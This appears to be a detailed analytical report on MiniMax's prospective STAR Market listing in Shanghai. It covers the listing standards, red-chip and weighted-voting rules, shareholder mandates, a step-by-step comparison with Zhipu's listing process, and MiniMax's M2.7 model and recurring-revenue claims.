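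MiniMax's closing share price on 29 May is not enough to establish whether it met the RMB 200 billion test. The price was above the threshold, equivalent to about HK$733 a share, but the test uses an average. MiniMax had traded for fewer than 120 days, so its average would have included every session since January, and the price had swung widely in that time.

A 120-day period ending on 16 October would have started around late April. The average was therefore well above that day's RMB 57 billion, but the fall since the start of June almost certainly kept it below RMB 200 billion. An application at the start of February 2027 would use prices from roughly mid-August onwards. MiniMax would not meet the higher threshold without an enormous rebound in its share price.

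The RMB 20 billion threshold looks safe. MiniMax's average market value would fall below it only if the shares traded at around HK$73 for months, which is less than half October's record low. Issuing new shares would change that figure slightly. The main uncertainty under this option is whether reviewers will accept that MiniMax has internationally leading technology and an advantage over its competitors.

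MiniMax does not have to be first in everything to pass, since the rules require only a "relative" advantage, but it would still have to explain why it stands out in a crowded field. On the day the exchange published Guideline No. 10, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which ranked first among globally available models on Code Arena. In this test of front-end programming, users compare models without knowing their names. Shanghai Securities News covered both companies' models in the same article, and reviewers may well compare them too.

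### Is the fifth standard needed?

On a plain reading of the CSRC's rules, MiniMax has to meet one of the two red-chip options, even if it meets the fifth standard. It also has to meet the weighted-voting test. If it passes both, it has no obvious need for the fifth standard, which would at most strengthen its case. Zhipu is a mainland company, so it has to choose among the ordinary standards.

The CSRC also treated the two routes as separate in its April 2024 draft on what counts as a science and technology company. The draft has four indicators, which cover research spending, research staff, patents and revenue. The revenue indicator does not apply to companies using the fifth standard or to red chips already listed abroad. The exemption for red chips would be pointless if they had to use the fifth standard anyway. MiniMax does not need the exemption, because RMB 300 million in annual revenue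 satisfies the indicator.

21st Century Business Herald disagreed, calling the fifth standard a perfect fit for companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu, whose training costs come long before their profits. It is right about the business model, but the exchange wrote Guideline No. 10 for good companies that have not yet built up "a certain scale of revenue", and MiniMax's revenue is already well above the fourth standard's RMB 300 million threshold.

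The 2025 and 2026 reforms still help MiniMax, mainly because they show that regulators want companies like it. A company that met the numerical requirements could wait a long time if regulators were reluctant to admit loss-makers. Between July 2023 and July 2026, the number of companies that had listed on the STAR Market while unprofitable rose only from 52 to 63, according to China Securities Journal's figures, even though the second and fourth standards allowed losses throughout.

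Guideline No. 10 is also a useful list of questions that reviewers may ask if MiniMax applies under another test. The RMB 20 billion option requires leading technology but doesn't specify how to prove it, and reviewers are unlikely to ignore the detailed criteria they have just adopted for AI models. CITIC Securities would be wise to prepare MiniMax's rankings, usage figures and state filings whichever test the company uses.

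Under the red-chip rules, the programme is meant for companies with a stable business model and "profit model", which could be a problem for MiniMax because it has yet to show that it can make a profit. This does not seem to rule MiniMax out, because the same rules have a provision for issuers that are still losing money, and they separately admit red chips in fields such as new-generation information technology. Reviewers could still reasonably ask MiniMax when it expects to stop making losses and what would have to change first.

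### The case for letting loss-makers in

Developers must pay for computing power and specialist staff before they know how well a model will sell. A profit requirement would push them to cut research while competitors were spending more. Bankers quoted by Shanghai Securities News said developers would have to choose between giving up the technological frontier for short-term profit and giving up on raising money in the mainland.

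The Shanghai Stock Exchange makes a similar case in *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). It argues that Chinese developers have reached a critical stage of commercialisation and urgently need the capital market's support. It also treats large-scale use as strong evidence that a model can work as a business.

Developers outside China also make losses. OpenAI had about US$13 billion in revenue and about US$34 billion in costs in 2025, according to press reports cited by 21st Century Business Herald. A loss therefore doesn't mean that MiniMax is unusually badly run, but the comparison doesn't show that either company will earn the money back. Large-scale use is also weaker evidence than the exchange suggests, because a company can attract many users by charging less than its models cost to run.

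The STAR Market's record partly supports the reformers. Of the 52 companies that had listed without a profit by July 2023, at least 20 must have made one by July 2025, because only 32 unprofitable companies moved into the growth tier. That is a respectable number for young technology companies, but many of the 52 were drug developers. A patented drug can bring in steady income for years, while an AI model may need replacing within months.

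In Huanqiu's review of the board's first seven years, Liu Yi, a strategist at CITIC Securities, said that by June 2026 drug companies had proved that the reformed system worked and AI companies were starting to meet expectations. CITIC Securities is preparing MiniMax for its listing, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

### The objection from investor protection

The main weakness of Guideline No. 10 is that its milestone is open to interpretation. It sets no number for "large-scale use", whereas a drug developer needs another regulator's permission for a phase II trial and a rocket either reaches orbit or does not. Companies can tune their models to do well in evaluations, and free downloads show interest but bring in no money. Much therefore depends on the exchange's reviewers and the sponsor, which earns its fees from getting companies listed.

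Supporters of the reforms accept part of this criticism. China Securities Journal praised the STAR Market for judging companies on their potential, but said that assessing young companies' technology and commercial prospects was one of the hard problems still to solve.

Regulators have mostly responded with warnings and disclosure requirements. The "U" label marks a company as unprofitable. Under Guideline No. 10, the prospectus must explain the risk that research fails or sales fall short, and the sponsor must check the company's claims and give a clear opinion on them. Under the CSRC's red-chip rules, registration is not a judgement on a company's profitability or investment value, and investors bear the risk themselves.

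The exchange also restricts who can trade on the STAR Market. When the board opened in 2019, individuals needed at least RMB 500,000 in their accounts and two years of trading experience. Smaller investors can still take part through funds. The rule keeps out many people who could not afford a large loss, but people with RMB 500,000 may still be bad at valuing an AI developer.

A stronger protection limits sales by insiders. Under the CSRC's red-chip rules, the controlling shareholders, directors and senior managers of a loss-making issuer may not sell its mainland-listed shares until it makes a profit. This may restrict MiniMax's insiders less than it seems to, because the rule covers only mainland-listed shares, and Yan and the other insiders acquired their holdings before there were any. Unless MiniMax or the regulators added a further restriction, the rule would not stop them from selling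 in Hong Kong while the company was losing money.

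## What a Cayman company can issue in Shanghai

A red-chip company can sell mainland investors either its own ordinary shares or Chinese depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares held abroad. MiniMax seems to be planning ordinary shares. Its May announcement defined the RMB shares as ordinary shares, and the title of CITIC Securities' second tutoring report, as Eastmoney gave it, refers to a first public offering of shares (股票). MiniMax could still switch to depositary receipts before it applies.

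### Ordinary shares or depositary receipts

If MiniMax issues ordinary shares, a buyer in Shanghai will own the same kind of share as a buyer in Hong Kong. If it issues depositary receipts instead, a bank or another approved institution, called the depositary, holds the shares and issues receipts against them. The depositary is the shareholder on the company's register. It passes dividends on to the receipt holders and votes as they instruct, usually for a fee. The holders' rights depend largely on the deposit agreement.

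Depositary receipts have one legal advantage over ordinary shares in a Cayman company. Chinese rules require the deposit agreement to place disputes under Chinese law and in mainland courts, and buyers of ordinary shares have no such agreement.

A receipt can also represent a fraction of a share, which would make the smallest order more affordable. Orders on the STAR Market start at 200 shares, which would cost about RMB 33,000 at MiniMax's mid-October price of HK$189.80. If ten receipts represented one share, the smallest order would cost about RMB 3,300. But MiniMax could achieve the same reduction by splitting its shares, so this is a weak reason to add a depositary.

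Ordinary shares look like the better choice for MiniMax. They are simpler, mainland investors know them, and other Hong Kong-listed Cayman companies have already issued them in Shanghai.

### SMIC, InnoCare and Ninebot

The chipmaker SMIC, a Cayman company listed in Hong Kong since 2004, began trading ordinary shares on the STAR Market on 16 July 2020. The exchange accepted its application on 1 June, and the listing committee approved it 18 days later. SMIC had planned to raise RMB 20 billion but raised about RMB 46 billion, or about RMB 53 billion with the over-allotment. It was China's most important chipmaker as American export controls grew, so its quick approval is a poor guide for other companies.

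InnoCare, a drug developer, is closer to MiniMax in age and finances. It is also a Cayman company and listed in Hong Kong in March 2020. It was still making losses when it sold ordinary shares in Shanghai, where trading began on 21 September 2022. InnoCare raised about RMB 2.9 billion, short of the RMB 4 billion it had planned.

Ninebot, which makes electric scooters, issued depositary receipts, ten of which represent one share. It applied in April 2019 and began trading on 29 October 2020, after raising about RMB 1.3 billion. It also had weighted voting rights, with five votes for each of its founders' shares, but was not listed anywhere else.

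These cases show that the exchange will accept a Cayman issuer, ordinary shares from a company already listed in Hong Kong, and weighted voting. None of the three companies combined all of these, as MiniMax would. Xiaomi, a Cayman company with weighted voting, came close in 2018, when it planned to sell depositary receipts on the mainland alongside its Hong Kong listing. It postponed the mainland sale and listed only in Hong Kong.

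### Two markets that do not mix

SMIC's Shanghai and Hong Kong shares carry the same rights, but holders cannot move them from one market to the other. MiniMax's would almost certainly work the same way, so someone who bought shares in Hong Kong could not sell them in Shanghai, even if the price there were much higher.

Investors cannot freely move shares between Shanghai and Hong Kong, so a company's share prices in the two markets can diverge. On SMIC's first day in Shanghai, its shares there roughly tripled while its Hong Kong shares fell by about a quarter. If investors could have moved shares freely, they would have bought in Hong Kong and sold in Shanghai until the gap closed.

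The barrier also protects Shanghai buyers from direct selling by MiniMax's early investors, who hold their shares on the Hong Kong side and would have to sell them there. Heavy selling in Hong Kong could still affect the Shanghai price, because investors in both markets own the same business.

Receipts would not necessarily remove the barrier. A receipt can in principle be exchanged for the share behind it, but only where regulators permit this, as they do within limits under the trading link between Shanghai and London.

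### Which law protects a buyer in Shanghai

Two legal systems would apply. China's Securities Law covers shares issued and traded in the mainland, wherever the company is incorporated. If MiniMax's prospectus contained a serious falsehood, Shanghai investors could therefore sue under mainland law. The law also allows a state-backed investor protection body to sue on behalf of every affected investor who does not opt out.

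Cayman law and MiniMax's articles of association govern the company's internal affairs, such as directors' duties, dividends and how shareholders can challenge a decision. The State Council's 2018 rules for red chips allow this, provided that mainland investors are, overall, protected at least as well as mainland law requires. Individual protections can therefore differ from those in mainland law, but the prospectus must explain the differences.

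A Cayman company, for example, can pay dividends out of the money shareholders originally put in, if it can still pay its debts. A mainland company must first make up its past losses. The Cayman rule is more generous to shareholders and less protective of creditors, though this makes little practical difference for a company that is burning cash.

Enforcement is harder to assess. A mainland judgment is not automatically enforceable in the Cayman Islands, but much of MiniMax's business and staff are in Shanghai, so a successful claimant might be able to collect without going abroad. Investors can check the prospectus for an undertaking by the Cayman parent to accept the jurisdiction of mainland courts.

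### Two sets of accounts and more frequent reports

MiniMax reports in US dollars under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). To list in Shanghai, a red chip can either prepare its accounts under Chinese standards or keep IFRS and add a reconciliation showing how the main figures would change under Chinese standards. The two sets of standards are now similar, so the work is more tedious than risky.

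MiniMax's 2025 balance sheet may still startle Shanghai readers because it shows liabilities exceeding assets by US$2.65 billion. Much of this gap came from preferred shares sold to private investors, which MiniMax had to record as a liability at their rising estimated value. When the company listed in January 2026, those shares became ordinary shares and no longer counted as a liability. The application will have to cover three years of accounts, so these figures will probably appear in the prospectus.

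MiniMax would have to report its results more often. Hong Kong requires annual and half-year results, while the STAR Market also requires reports for the first and third quarters. MiniMax would have to publish important news in both markets at the same time, so Hong Kong shareholders would also see the quarterly figures. Because MiniMax's sales and computing costs change quickly, these figures may be the most useful thing existing shareholders get from the listing.

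### Who controls the votes

MiniMax has Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. Only Class A shares trade in Hong Kong. Any RMB shares would almost certainly be Class A too, because Hong Kong's rules prevent a listed company from increasing the proportion of its shares that carry extra votes.

At the end of September 2026, MiniMax had 271,377,649 Class A shares and 81,102,534 Class B shares, which together carried 1,082,402,989 votes. Yan controlled 5,000,000 Class A and 74,102,534 Class B shares, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders dated 26 August. If his holding had not changed by the end of September, his share of the votes was:

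(5,000,000 + 10 × 74,102,534) ÷ 1,082,402,989 = 68.9%

He had 22.4% of the shares. The other 7 million Class B shares belong to a trust that Yun, the president, set up for herself.

Some reports give a lower figure for Yan. Taibo put the controlling shareholder's votes at 59.98% in June, but that figure covered only the votes of Alpha EXP, the largest of the companies through which Yan holds shares. With his other holdings, he had about 71.5% of the votes at the time.

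Issuing new Class A shares reduces Yan's share of the votes much less than his ownership. In July, MiniMax sold 35.6 million of them in a placing. MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026) put these at 11.35% of the existing shares but only 3.41% of the existing votes. Yan's ownership fell from 25.22% to 22.65%, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026), while his share of the votes fell from about 71.5% to 69.1%.

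A Shanghai offering would have the same effect. The table starts from the September share count and assumes that Yan neither buys nor sells.

| New Class A shares | Yan's share of the company | Yan's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 68.9% |
| 35 million | 20.4% | 66.8% |
| 69.8 million | 18.7% | 64.7% |
| 117.5 million (a quarter of the enlarged company) | 16.8% | 62.2% |

These figures exclude the convertible bonds that MiniMax issued in July. If holders converted all of them, MiniMax would issue 19.4 million more Class A shares, and Yan's share of the votes would fall to 67.7% even without a Shanghai offering. The conversion price is HK$335, far above the October share price, so holders had little reason to convert in October.

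Yan would lose his majority only if MiniMax issued about 410 million new Class A shares, more than all the shares it has now. Its charter authorises only 393 million Class A shares in total, which leaves about 122 million to issue, and the bonds could take up 19 million of those. Shareholders would therefore probably have to raise the limit before an offering as large as the one in the table's last row.

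His control could also end under Hong Kong's rules, which remove the extra votes from Class B shares if the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers them. Holders can also give up the extra votes by converting each Class B share into one Class A share. MiniMax had 85.8 million Class B shares before its Hong Kong listing and 81.1 million by July. The increase in its total share count matches the number of shares it sold in January, so the other 4.7 million Class B shares must have become Class A shares.

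### The mainland limits on weighted voting

The STAR Market allows weighted voting with restrictions. A special share can have at most ten times the votes of an ordinary one, which is the ratio MiniMax uses. Holders of special shares must be directors who have contributed substantially to the company, or entities those directors control. Together they must own at least 10% of the company, and ordinary shares must have at least 10% of the votes.

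MiniMax appears to pass all of these tests. Yan and Yun are both executive directors, Class B shares make up 23% of the company, and Class A shares have about 25% of the votes. Both hold most of their Class B shares through trusts, which reviewers may want to examine to confirm who controls the votes.

On some matters, every share has one vote whatever its class. In Hong Kong these include changes to the articles of association, the appointment of independent directors and auditors, and a voluntary winding-up. The STAR Market's list also includes mergers and splits. MiniMax might have to add mergers and splits to the list in its articles, which would slightly reduce Yan's power. A red chip can ask the exchange to adjust rules that conflict with the law where it is incorporated, so the mainland list may not apply in full.

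### The approvals MiniMax needs in Hong Kong

Once the board has a definite plan, the directors need shareholders' approval to issue the shares, which Hong Kong's rules allow in two forms. A general mandate lets directors issue shares up to a fixed limit, normally 20% of the existing total, without asking shareholders each time. A specific mandate covers a single share issue.

SMIC obtained a specific mandate for its Shanghai offering, and MiniMax has good reason to do the same. Mainland rules require a shareholder vote on the offering plan anyway, so a general mandate would not avoid a meeting. A company using a general mandate also cannot normally sell shares for cash at a discount of 20% or more to the recent market price.

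Yan could probably pass a specific mandate alone. It needs more than half of the votes cast, and he can vote unless he has a material interest in the deal that other shareholders do not share. If the Shanghai listing requires new articles, he will need other shareholders to agree, because changing the articles takes a large majority with one vote per share. Yan would then have about 22% of the votes instead of 69%, and Alibaba would have about 11% instead of under 4%.

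MiniMax would also need a waiver from the Hong Kong exchange, because its RMB shares would trade only in Shanghai. The exchange's rules normally require a company to list every new share of a class that already trades there.

### The general mandate and the September vote

At their annual meeting on 11 June 2026, MiniMax's shareholders gave the directors a general mandate to issue up to 62,727,061 Class A shares. The July placing used 35,600,000 of these, and the company set aside another 19,402,985 for the convertible bonds. Together, these took up 87.69% of the mandate in little more than a month, leaving MiniMax only 7,724,076 shares to issue before the next annual meeting, expected in mid-June 2027.

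The board asked shareholders to replace the mandate early with one that would let the directors issue up to 69,847,061 shares, or 20% of those in issue. If the directors used all of it, existing public shareholders' stake would fall from 62.44% to 52.04%. The board argued that waiting until the following June would leave MiniMax with little room to raise equity for about nine months. An obvious objection is that shareholders had approved one 20% limit in June, and the board wanted another three months later.

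Hong Kong's rules guard against this by barring a controlling shareholder from voting in favour of an early renewal, so Yan's side abstained at the meeting on 15 September. The new mandate passed with 94.86% of the votes, according to MiniMax's *于2026年9月15日（星期二）举行的股东特别大会的投票表决结果* (2026).

That total includes 70 million votes from the Class B shares in Yun's trust. Among Class A votes, support was 91.56%, so the mandate would have passed easily without the Class B votes. But only about 45% of the eligible Class A shares voted. The 8.44% of Class A votes against was high for that meeting, where hardly anyone opposed two agreements with Alibaba, so some shareholders evidently minded the dilution.

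The vote did not approve a Shanghai offering. In August, almost three months after tutoring began, MiniMax said it had no concrete plan to use the new mandate and was not negotiating any fundraising. The board may have intended the mandate for further share sales in Hong Kong, or it may have considered the Shanghai plan too vague to count as concrete.

Timing is another reason to expect a separate vote. The new mandate expires at the 2027 annual meeting, unless shareholders cancel it sooner, and Shanghai trading may well start later than that.

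## Zhipu's listing process as a comparison

Zhipu, the Beijing developer that listed in Hong Kong a day before MiniMax, is further along in its Shanghai listing. It has finished tutoring, and its shareholders have approved a plan to raise RMB 15 billion. But by early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the Shanghai exchange had accepted an application from it.

A team led by Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu in June 2019. Its 2025 revenue rose 132% to RMB 724 million, about a third more than MiniMax's, and it lost about RMB 4.7 billion, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). In June 2026 the company changed its English name to Z.AI, which appears on its newer filings.

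### Fourteen months of tutoring

Zhipu registered for tutoring with the CSRC's Beijing office on 14 April 2025, almost nine months before its Hong Kong listing. Some reports imply a later start. In February 2026, DoNews reported that Zhipu planned a "second listing" in Shanghai, while Eastmoney's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”* (2026) dated Zhipu's return to the mainland market from the beginning of June. Those dates mark new decisions about a process already under way.

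The investment bank CICC began the tutoring alone, and Guotai Haitong, another securities firm, joined in February 2026. CICC later withdrew, leaving Guotai Haitong as the only tutoring firm by 17 June, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026), which gave no reason for the withdrawal. The change does not seem to have delayed Zhipu, since Guotai Haitong had been involved for four months by then.

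The process sped up in June. Zhipu's board approved the Shanghai share sale on 1 June, and the company sent shareholders the details the same day. The CSRC changed the tutoring status to "tutoring acceptance" on 17 June. Shareholders approved the sale on 22 June with no votes against, according to Zhipu's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026).

### The withdrawal rumour

In early July some media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn its tutoring filing. Zhipu denied this on 7 July and suggested that someone was spreading the story to move the share price. It pointed out that shareholders had approved the plan and that the CSRC's website showed the tutoring as complete, according to Wei (2026), in *撤回A股上市辅导备案？*.

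The denial is convincing because anyone could check the CSRC's website. The rumour may have started when someone saw CICC withdraw its filing and missed that Guotai Haitong was still there. This is a guess, but it is a good reason to check the name of the securities firm before believing a similar report about MiniMax.

### Has Zhipu applied?

On 16 September Zhipu told analysts that it had completed tutoring acceptance in June and was at the stage before the exchange accepts an application, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱分析师交流会* (2026). This wording leaves open whether Zhipu had sent the exchange anything, such as a draft for private review.

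Zhipu also told the analysts that it would not raise equity from new investors between 30 September and its STAR Market listing. Reviewers look closely at shareholders who bought in shortly before a company applies, so a company that expects to apply fairly soon has a reason to make this commitment. Otherwise it has little reason to do so.

A shareholder vote in November also suggests that Zhipu was still preparing to list. In June, shareholders had confirmed its dealings with related parties from the start of 2023 to 31 March 2026. On 13 November, they confirmed the dealings for the nine months to 30 September, according to Zhipu's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026). Mainland applicants must report such dealings for the whole period their accounts cover. Most likely, the March accounts were going out of date and Zhipu was updating its application with September figures.

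Accounts to 30 September would normally be valid until the end of March 2027, or the end of June with the full extension. Zhipu's letter of tutoring completion also expires around then, and the shareholders' approval expires on 22 June 2027. Renewing the approval should be easy, but repeating the tutoring and acceptance would be a setback. Zhipu can therefore wait a few more months without much harm.

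Zhipu had issued no A-shares by 30 November, according to its monthly return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). The return lists shares already issued, so it would not reveal a pending application.

### The plan to raise RMB 15 billion

Zhipu plans to spend RMB 12 billion of the proceeds on its general-purpose foundation models and RMB 2 billion on the platform through which customers pay to use them. The remaining RMB 1 billion is for working capital.

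Zhipu's new shares would make up between 2% and 8% of its total shares after the offering. In June that meant 9.1 million to 38.8 million shares, before any over-allotment. Zhipu has since issued more shares in Hong Kong, so 8% would now be about 42.4 million.

The fall in Zhipu's Hong Kong share price has made the target harder to reach. At the 17 June close of HK$1,660, and at RMB 0.87 per Hong Kong dollar, Zhipu could have raised RMB 15 billion by selling about 2.3% of the enlarged company. On the morning of 20 November, the shares traded at HK$323.60, National Business Daily reported. At that price, Zhipu would need to sell almost 10%, and the 8% maximum would raise only about RMB 12 billion.

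To raise the full amount within the limit, Zhipu would have to sell its Shanghai shares for about 26% more than the Hong Kong price. This is possible, since A-shares often trade at a premium. Otherwise it could ask shareholders for a higher limit or raise less money.

Since its board approved the plan to raise RMB 15 billion in Shanghai, Zhipu has raised about RMB 61 billion before costs, four times that target. In July it sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares in Hong Kong, according to National Business Daily's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). In September it sold another HK$15.7 billion of shares and RMB 20.1 billion of convertible bonds, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026).

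Reviewers could reasonably ask why Zhipu still needs the Shanghai money. After the September fundraising, Zhipu told analysts that a shortage of computing power was no longer the main limit on its short-term growth. MiniMax may face the same question, because it also raised money in Hong Kong in July.

Zhipu may soon have to pay some of the money back, because its convertible bonds fall due in 2027. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, almost three times the November price, so they will want cash unless the shares recover. The Shanghai plan sets aside no money for this, though the proceeds could free other funds.

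Bae (2026), in *'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까*, described another motive: investors saw the Shanghai listing as a way to increase Zhipu's value by drawing on mainland capital as well as the global investors who dominate Hong Kong. This helps explain why the Shanghai sale is small compared with what Zhipu has raised in Hong Kong.

### The two companies step by step

| Step | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
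| Hong Kong listing | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Tutoring filed | 14 April 2025, Beijing | 29 May 2026, Shanghai |
| Tutoring firm | CICC, then both firms, then Guotai Haitong alone | CITIC Securities |
| Board approves a definite plan | 1 June 2026 | Not announced |
| Amount to be raised | RMB 15 billion | Not stated |
| Acceptance begins | 17 June 2026 | No sign yet |
| Shareholders approve | 22 June 2026 | No vote called |
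| Tutoring complete | June 2026 | No |
| Application to the exchange | None known by early December | None |

Zhipu was further along than MiniMax, although the two companies announced their Shanghai news within a few days of each other. On 1 June Zhipu had a plan to put to shareholders after more than a year of pre-listing tutoring. MiniMax had said only that it would explore a listing, and 1 June was its first trading day after that announcement.

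### What MiniMax can expect to repeat

MiniMax's Hong Kong announcements may again be the best early warning, since Zhipu published its plan in Hong Kong 16 days before its tutoring status changed. MiniMax could follow a different order, but it also needs a plan for the proceeds before it can finish its prospectus.

The list of things Zhipu's shareholders voted on is a good guide to what MiniMax's would see. Besides the share sale itself, they approved:

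- how to treat the losses built up before the listing
- a three-year plan to support the share price
- a three-year dividend plan
- measures to offset dilution
- the company's promises to investors, and what happens if it breaks them

SMIC, a Cayman company like MiniMax, put a similar package to its shareholders in 2020. Most of the list therefore comes from the mainland listing process and has little to do with where a company is incorporated.

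Zhipu's wait since June shows that completing tutoring does not necessarily lead to a quick application, even when a company has an approved plan and regulators want AI listings. If MiniMax enters acceptance this winter, its application could still be months away.

If the exchange accepts Zhipu's application first, its published questions and Zhipu's replies would be more useful to MiniMax than anything in the timeline so far, because they would show how reviewers judge a model developer's technology, computing costs and chances of making a profit. MiniMax could then prepare its own answers before applying.

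### What will be different for MiniMax

Zhipu's 14 months of tutoring are a poor guide to how long MiniMax will need. Zhipu was preparing its Hong Kong listing for much of that time, and it also changed securities firms. MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong when its tutoring began, so its accounts and governance should have needed less work. However, MiniMax's lawyers, unlike Zhipu's, have to apply mainland rules to a Cayman company with weighted voting rights.

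The two companies also face different entry tests. As a mainland company, Zhipu can use the fourth listing standard, whose thresholds it easily meets, so it probably does not need the fifth. Zhipu's approval under an ordinary standard would not show whether MiniMax qualifies as a red chip.

The listing would also benefit Zhipu's existing shareholders more than MiniMax's. About 224.5 million Zhipu shares, or 46% of the company, are not listed anywhere. Unlisted shares in a mainland company normally become A-shares when it lists in Shanghai, and their holders can sell them there after any waiting period. These holders therefore have a strong reason to support Zhipu's plan, while MiniMax's early investors would not gain a similar way to sell their shares.

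Zhipu's unanimous vote is also weak evidence of how MiniMax's vote would go. Yan would need support from outside shareholders to change MiniMax's articles, and they may be less willing to accept dilution than Zhipu's were in June, when Zhipu's share price was close to a record high.

### Other developers heading for the mainland

ModelBest, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University language laboratory, filed for tutoring in August 2026. It makes small models that run on phones, cars and other devices. It raised more than RMB 5 billion in the first half of the year at a valuation above RMB 20 billion, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026). The filing did not specify a board, although the headline names the STAR Market.

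ModelBest also uses CITIC Securities, which could help both companies because the firm can apply what it learns from one listing to the other. ModelBest may be a better test of the exchange's new AI guideline than Zhipu or MiniMax if its revenue is too low for the other standards. Gasgoo counted 43 million downloads of ModelBest's models, but the company would still have to show that people use them on a large scale.

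DeepSeek is the most prominent of the Chinese developers that 21st Century Business Herald describes as close to seeking a listing. In June it completed its first outside fundraising, of more than RMB 50 billion, at a valuation that may have passed RMB 400 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in RMB 20 billion, and the outside investors got no voting rights. The fundraising is not a step towards a listing, and a company that can raise so much privately has less need of one. If DeepSeek decided to list, though, it could draw a lot of attention and money away from MiniMax.

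### What being first in Shanghai might bring

The first large-model developer to list in Shanghai would, for a while, be the only one whose shares mainland investors could buy there, which could support a higher price. Zhipu is the favourite to list first because it has finished the steps MiniMax is still working on.

The Hong Kong listings suggest that listing second need not be a big disadvantage. Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion on 8 January. MiniMax raised more the next day, and its shares doubled on their debut. But the listings were only a day apart, so investors could consider both companies at once. In Shanghai the gap could be many months, and fund managers might spend most of the money they had set aside for AI developers on Zhipu before MiniMax lists.

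Going first also has disadvantages. Zhipu would have to answer questions that reviewers have never asked a large-model developer, and the exchange might take longer to review a case that will guide later ones. Investors would have no similar Shanghai-listed share to use as a guide to price. MiniMax could learn from Zhipu's experience without facing the same difficulties.

A strong debut by Zhipu would make it easier for MiniMax's board to commit to a plan, while a weak debut or a withdrawn application would give the board a reason to wait.

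## The M2.7 model and the doubling of recurring revenue

On 28 May 2026, the day before it signed the tutoring agreement, MiniMax announced that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had more than doubled in two months. ARR is the current rate of repeating sales projected over a year, and auditors do not check it. MiniMax's main new product in those two months was a text model called M2.7. The half-year accounts published in August support the claim of growth but do not show how much of it came from M2.7.

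### What M2.7 is

MiniMax released M2.7 on 18 March, about a month after M2.5, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The company built it mainly for agents, programs that work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. NVIDIA (2026), which offers M2.7 on its site, lists coding, long software projects, repairs to live systems and office documents among the model's uses.

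M2.7 has 230 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. It chooses among 256 small sub-networks, called experts, for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its full size suggests.

BestHub's *MiniMax M2.7 Self‑Trains and Rivals GPT‑5 & Opus 4.6 on Eight Benchmarks* lists M2.7 at US$1.20 per million tokens, or US$0.06 for text the system has already stored. The US$1.20 is probably the price for text the model writes. MiniMax charged the same for text written by standard M2.5, according to prices in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, so the new model does not seem to have cost customers more.

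Customers could not download M2.7 until 11 April, when MiniMax published the weights, the files needed to run it. The licence allows free use only for non-commercial purposes and requires MiniMax's written permission for anything else. NVIDIA misleadingly describes it as a modified version of MIT, a very permissive standard licence. A MiniMax employee conceded in a discussion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that the licence "isn't perfect", and also described "real internal disagreement" over whether to release the weights.

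The licence affects revenue because cloud companies such as Fireworks AI, which had hosted earlier MiniMax models, could not simply download M2.7 and sell access to it.

### The model's part in its own development

MiniMax promoted M2.7 as its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". The role it describes is useful but narrower than that phrase suggests. Researchers on its reinforcement learning team, who train models by rewarding good results, gave much of their routine work to an internal version of M2.7, which searched the literature, launched experiments, read logs and fixed code. MiniMax estimates that the model could handle 30% to 50% of this workflow, while people made the critical decisions.

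In another experiment, M2.7 worked on a scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work on a task. For more than 100 rounds, it examined failures, changed the code, ran tests and kept or reversed the change. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests, but outsiders cannot check this figure because the tests are private. The gains came from better settings, more specific instructions and a check for endless loops, none of which changed M2.7's own parameters.

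MiniMax also published results on tests with public names:

| Test | Type of work | M2.7's result | MiniMax's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pro | Software engineering | 56.22% | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GDPval-AA | Professional office tasks | Rating of 1,495 | Behind Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| MLE Bench Lite | 22 machine-learning competitions | Medals in 66.6% | Opus 4.6 75.7%, GPT-5.4 71.2%, Gemini 3.1 66.6% |
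| Toolathon | Using software tools | 46.3% | "Global top tier" |

The MLE Bench Lite figure is the average of three 24-hour runs. The best run won 15 medals, nine of them gold. On these numbers, M2.7 performed nearly as well as the leading American models of March 2026, at a low price. Its rivals have since released newer models, so the table is of little use for judging MiniMax today.

### Usage on OpenRouter

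OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account. It ranks models by the number of tokens they process. On MiniMax's March results call, which Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* transcribed, Yan said that M2 was the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion tokens in a day on OpenRouter, and that M2.5 led the rankings for two weeks.

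Neither claim concerns M2.7, and MiniMax gave no OpenRouter figure for it in the release or the half-year results. Most of the ARR must come from outside OpenRouter anyway, though a high ranking there is good advertising. If customers paid US$1.20 per million tokens, 50 billion tokens a day would bring in about US$22 million a year. The real sum would be lower, since input tokens cost less than output tokens.

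### How MiniMax arrives at its ARR

Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months* described the growth announced in May as more than 100% over two months. The announcement also included the user total that Yun gave in late May.

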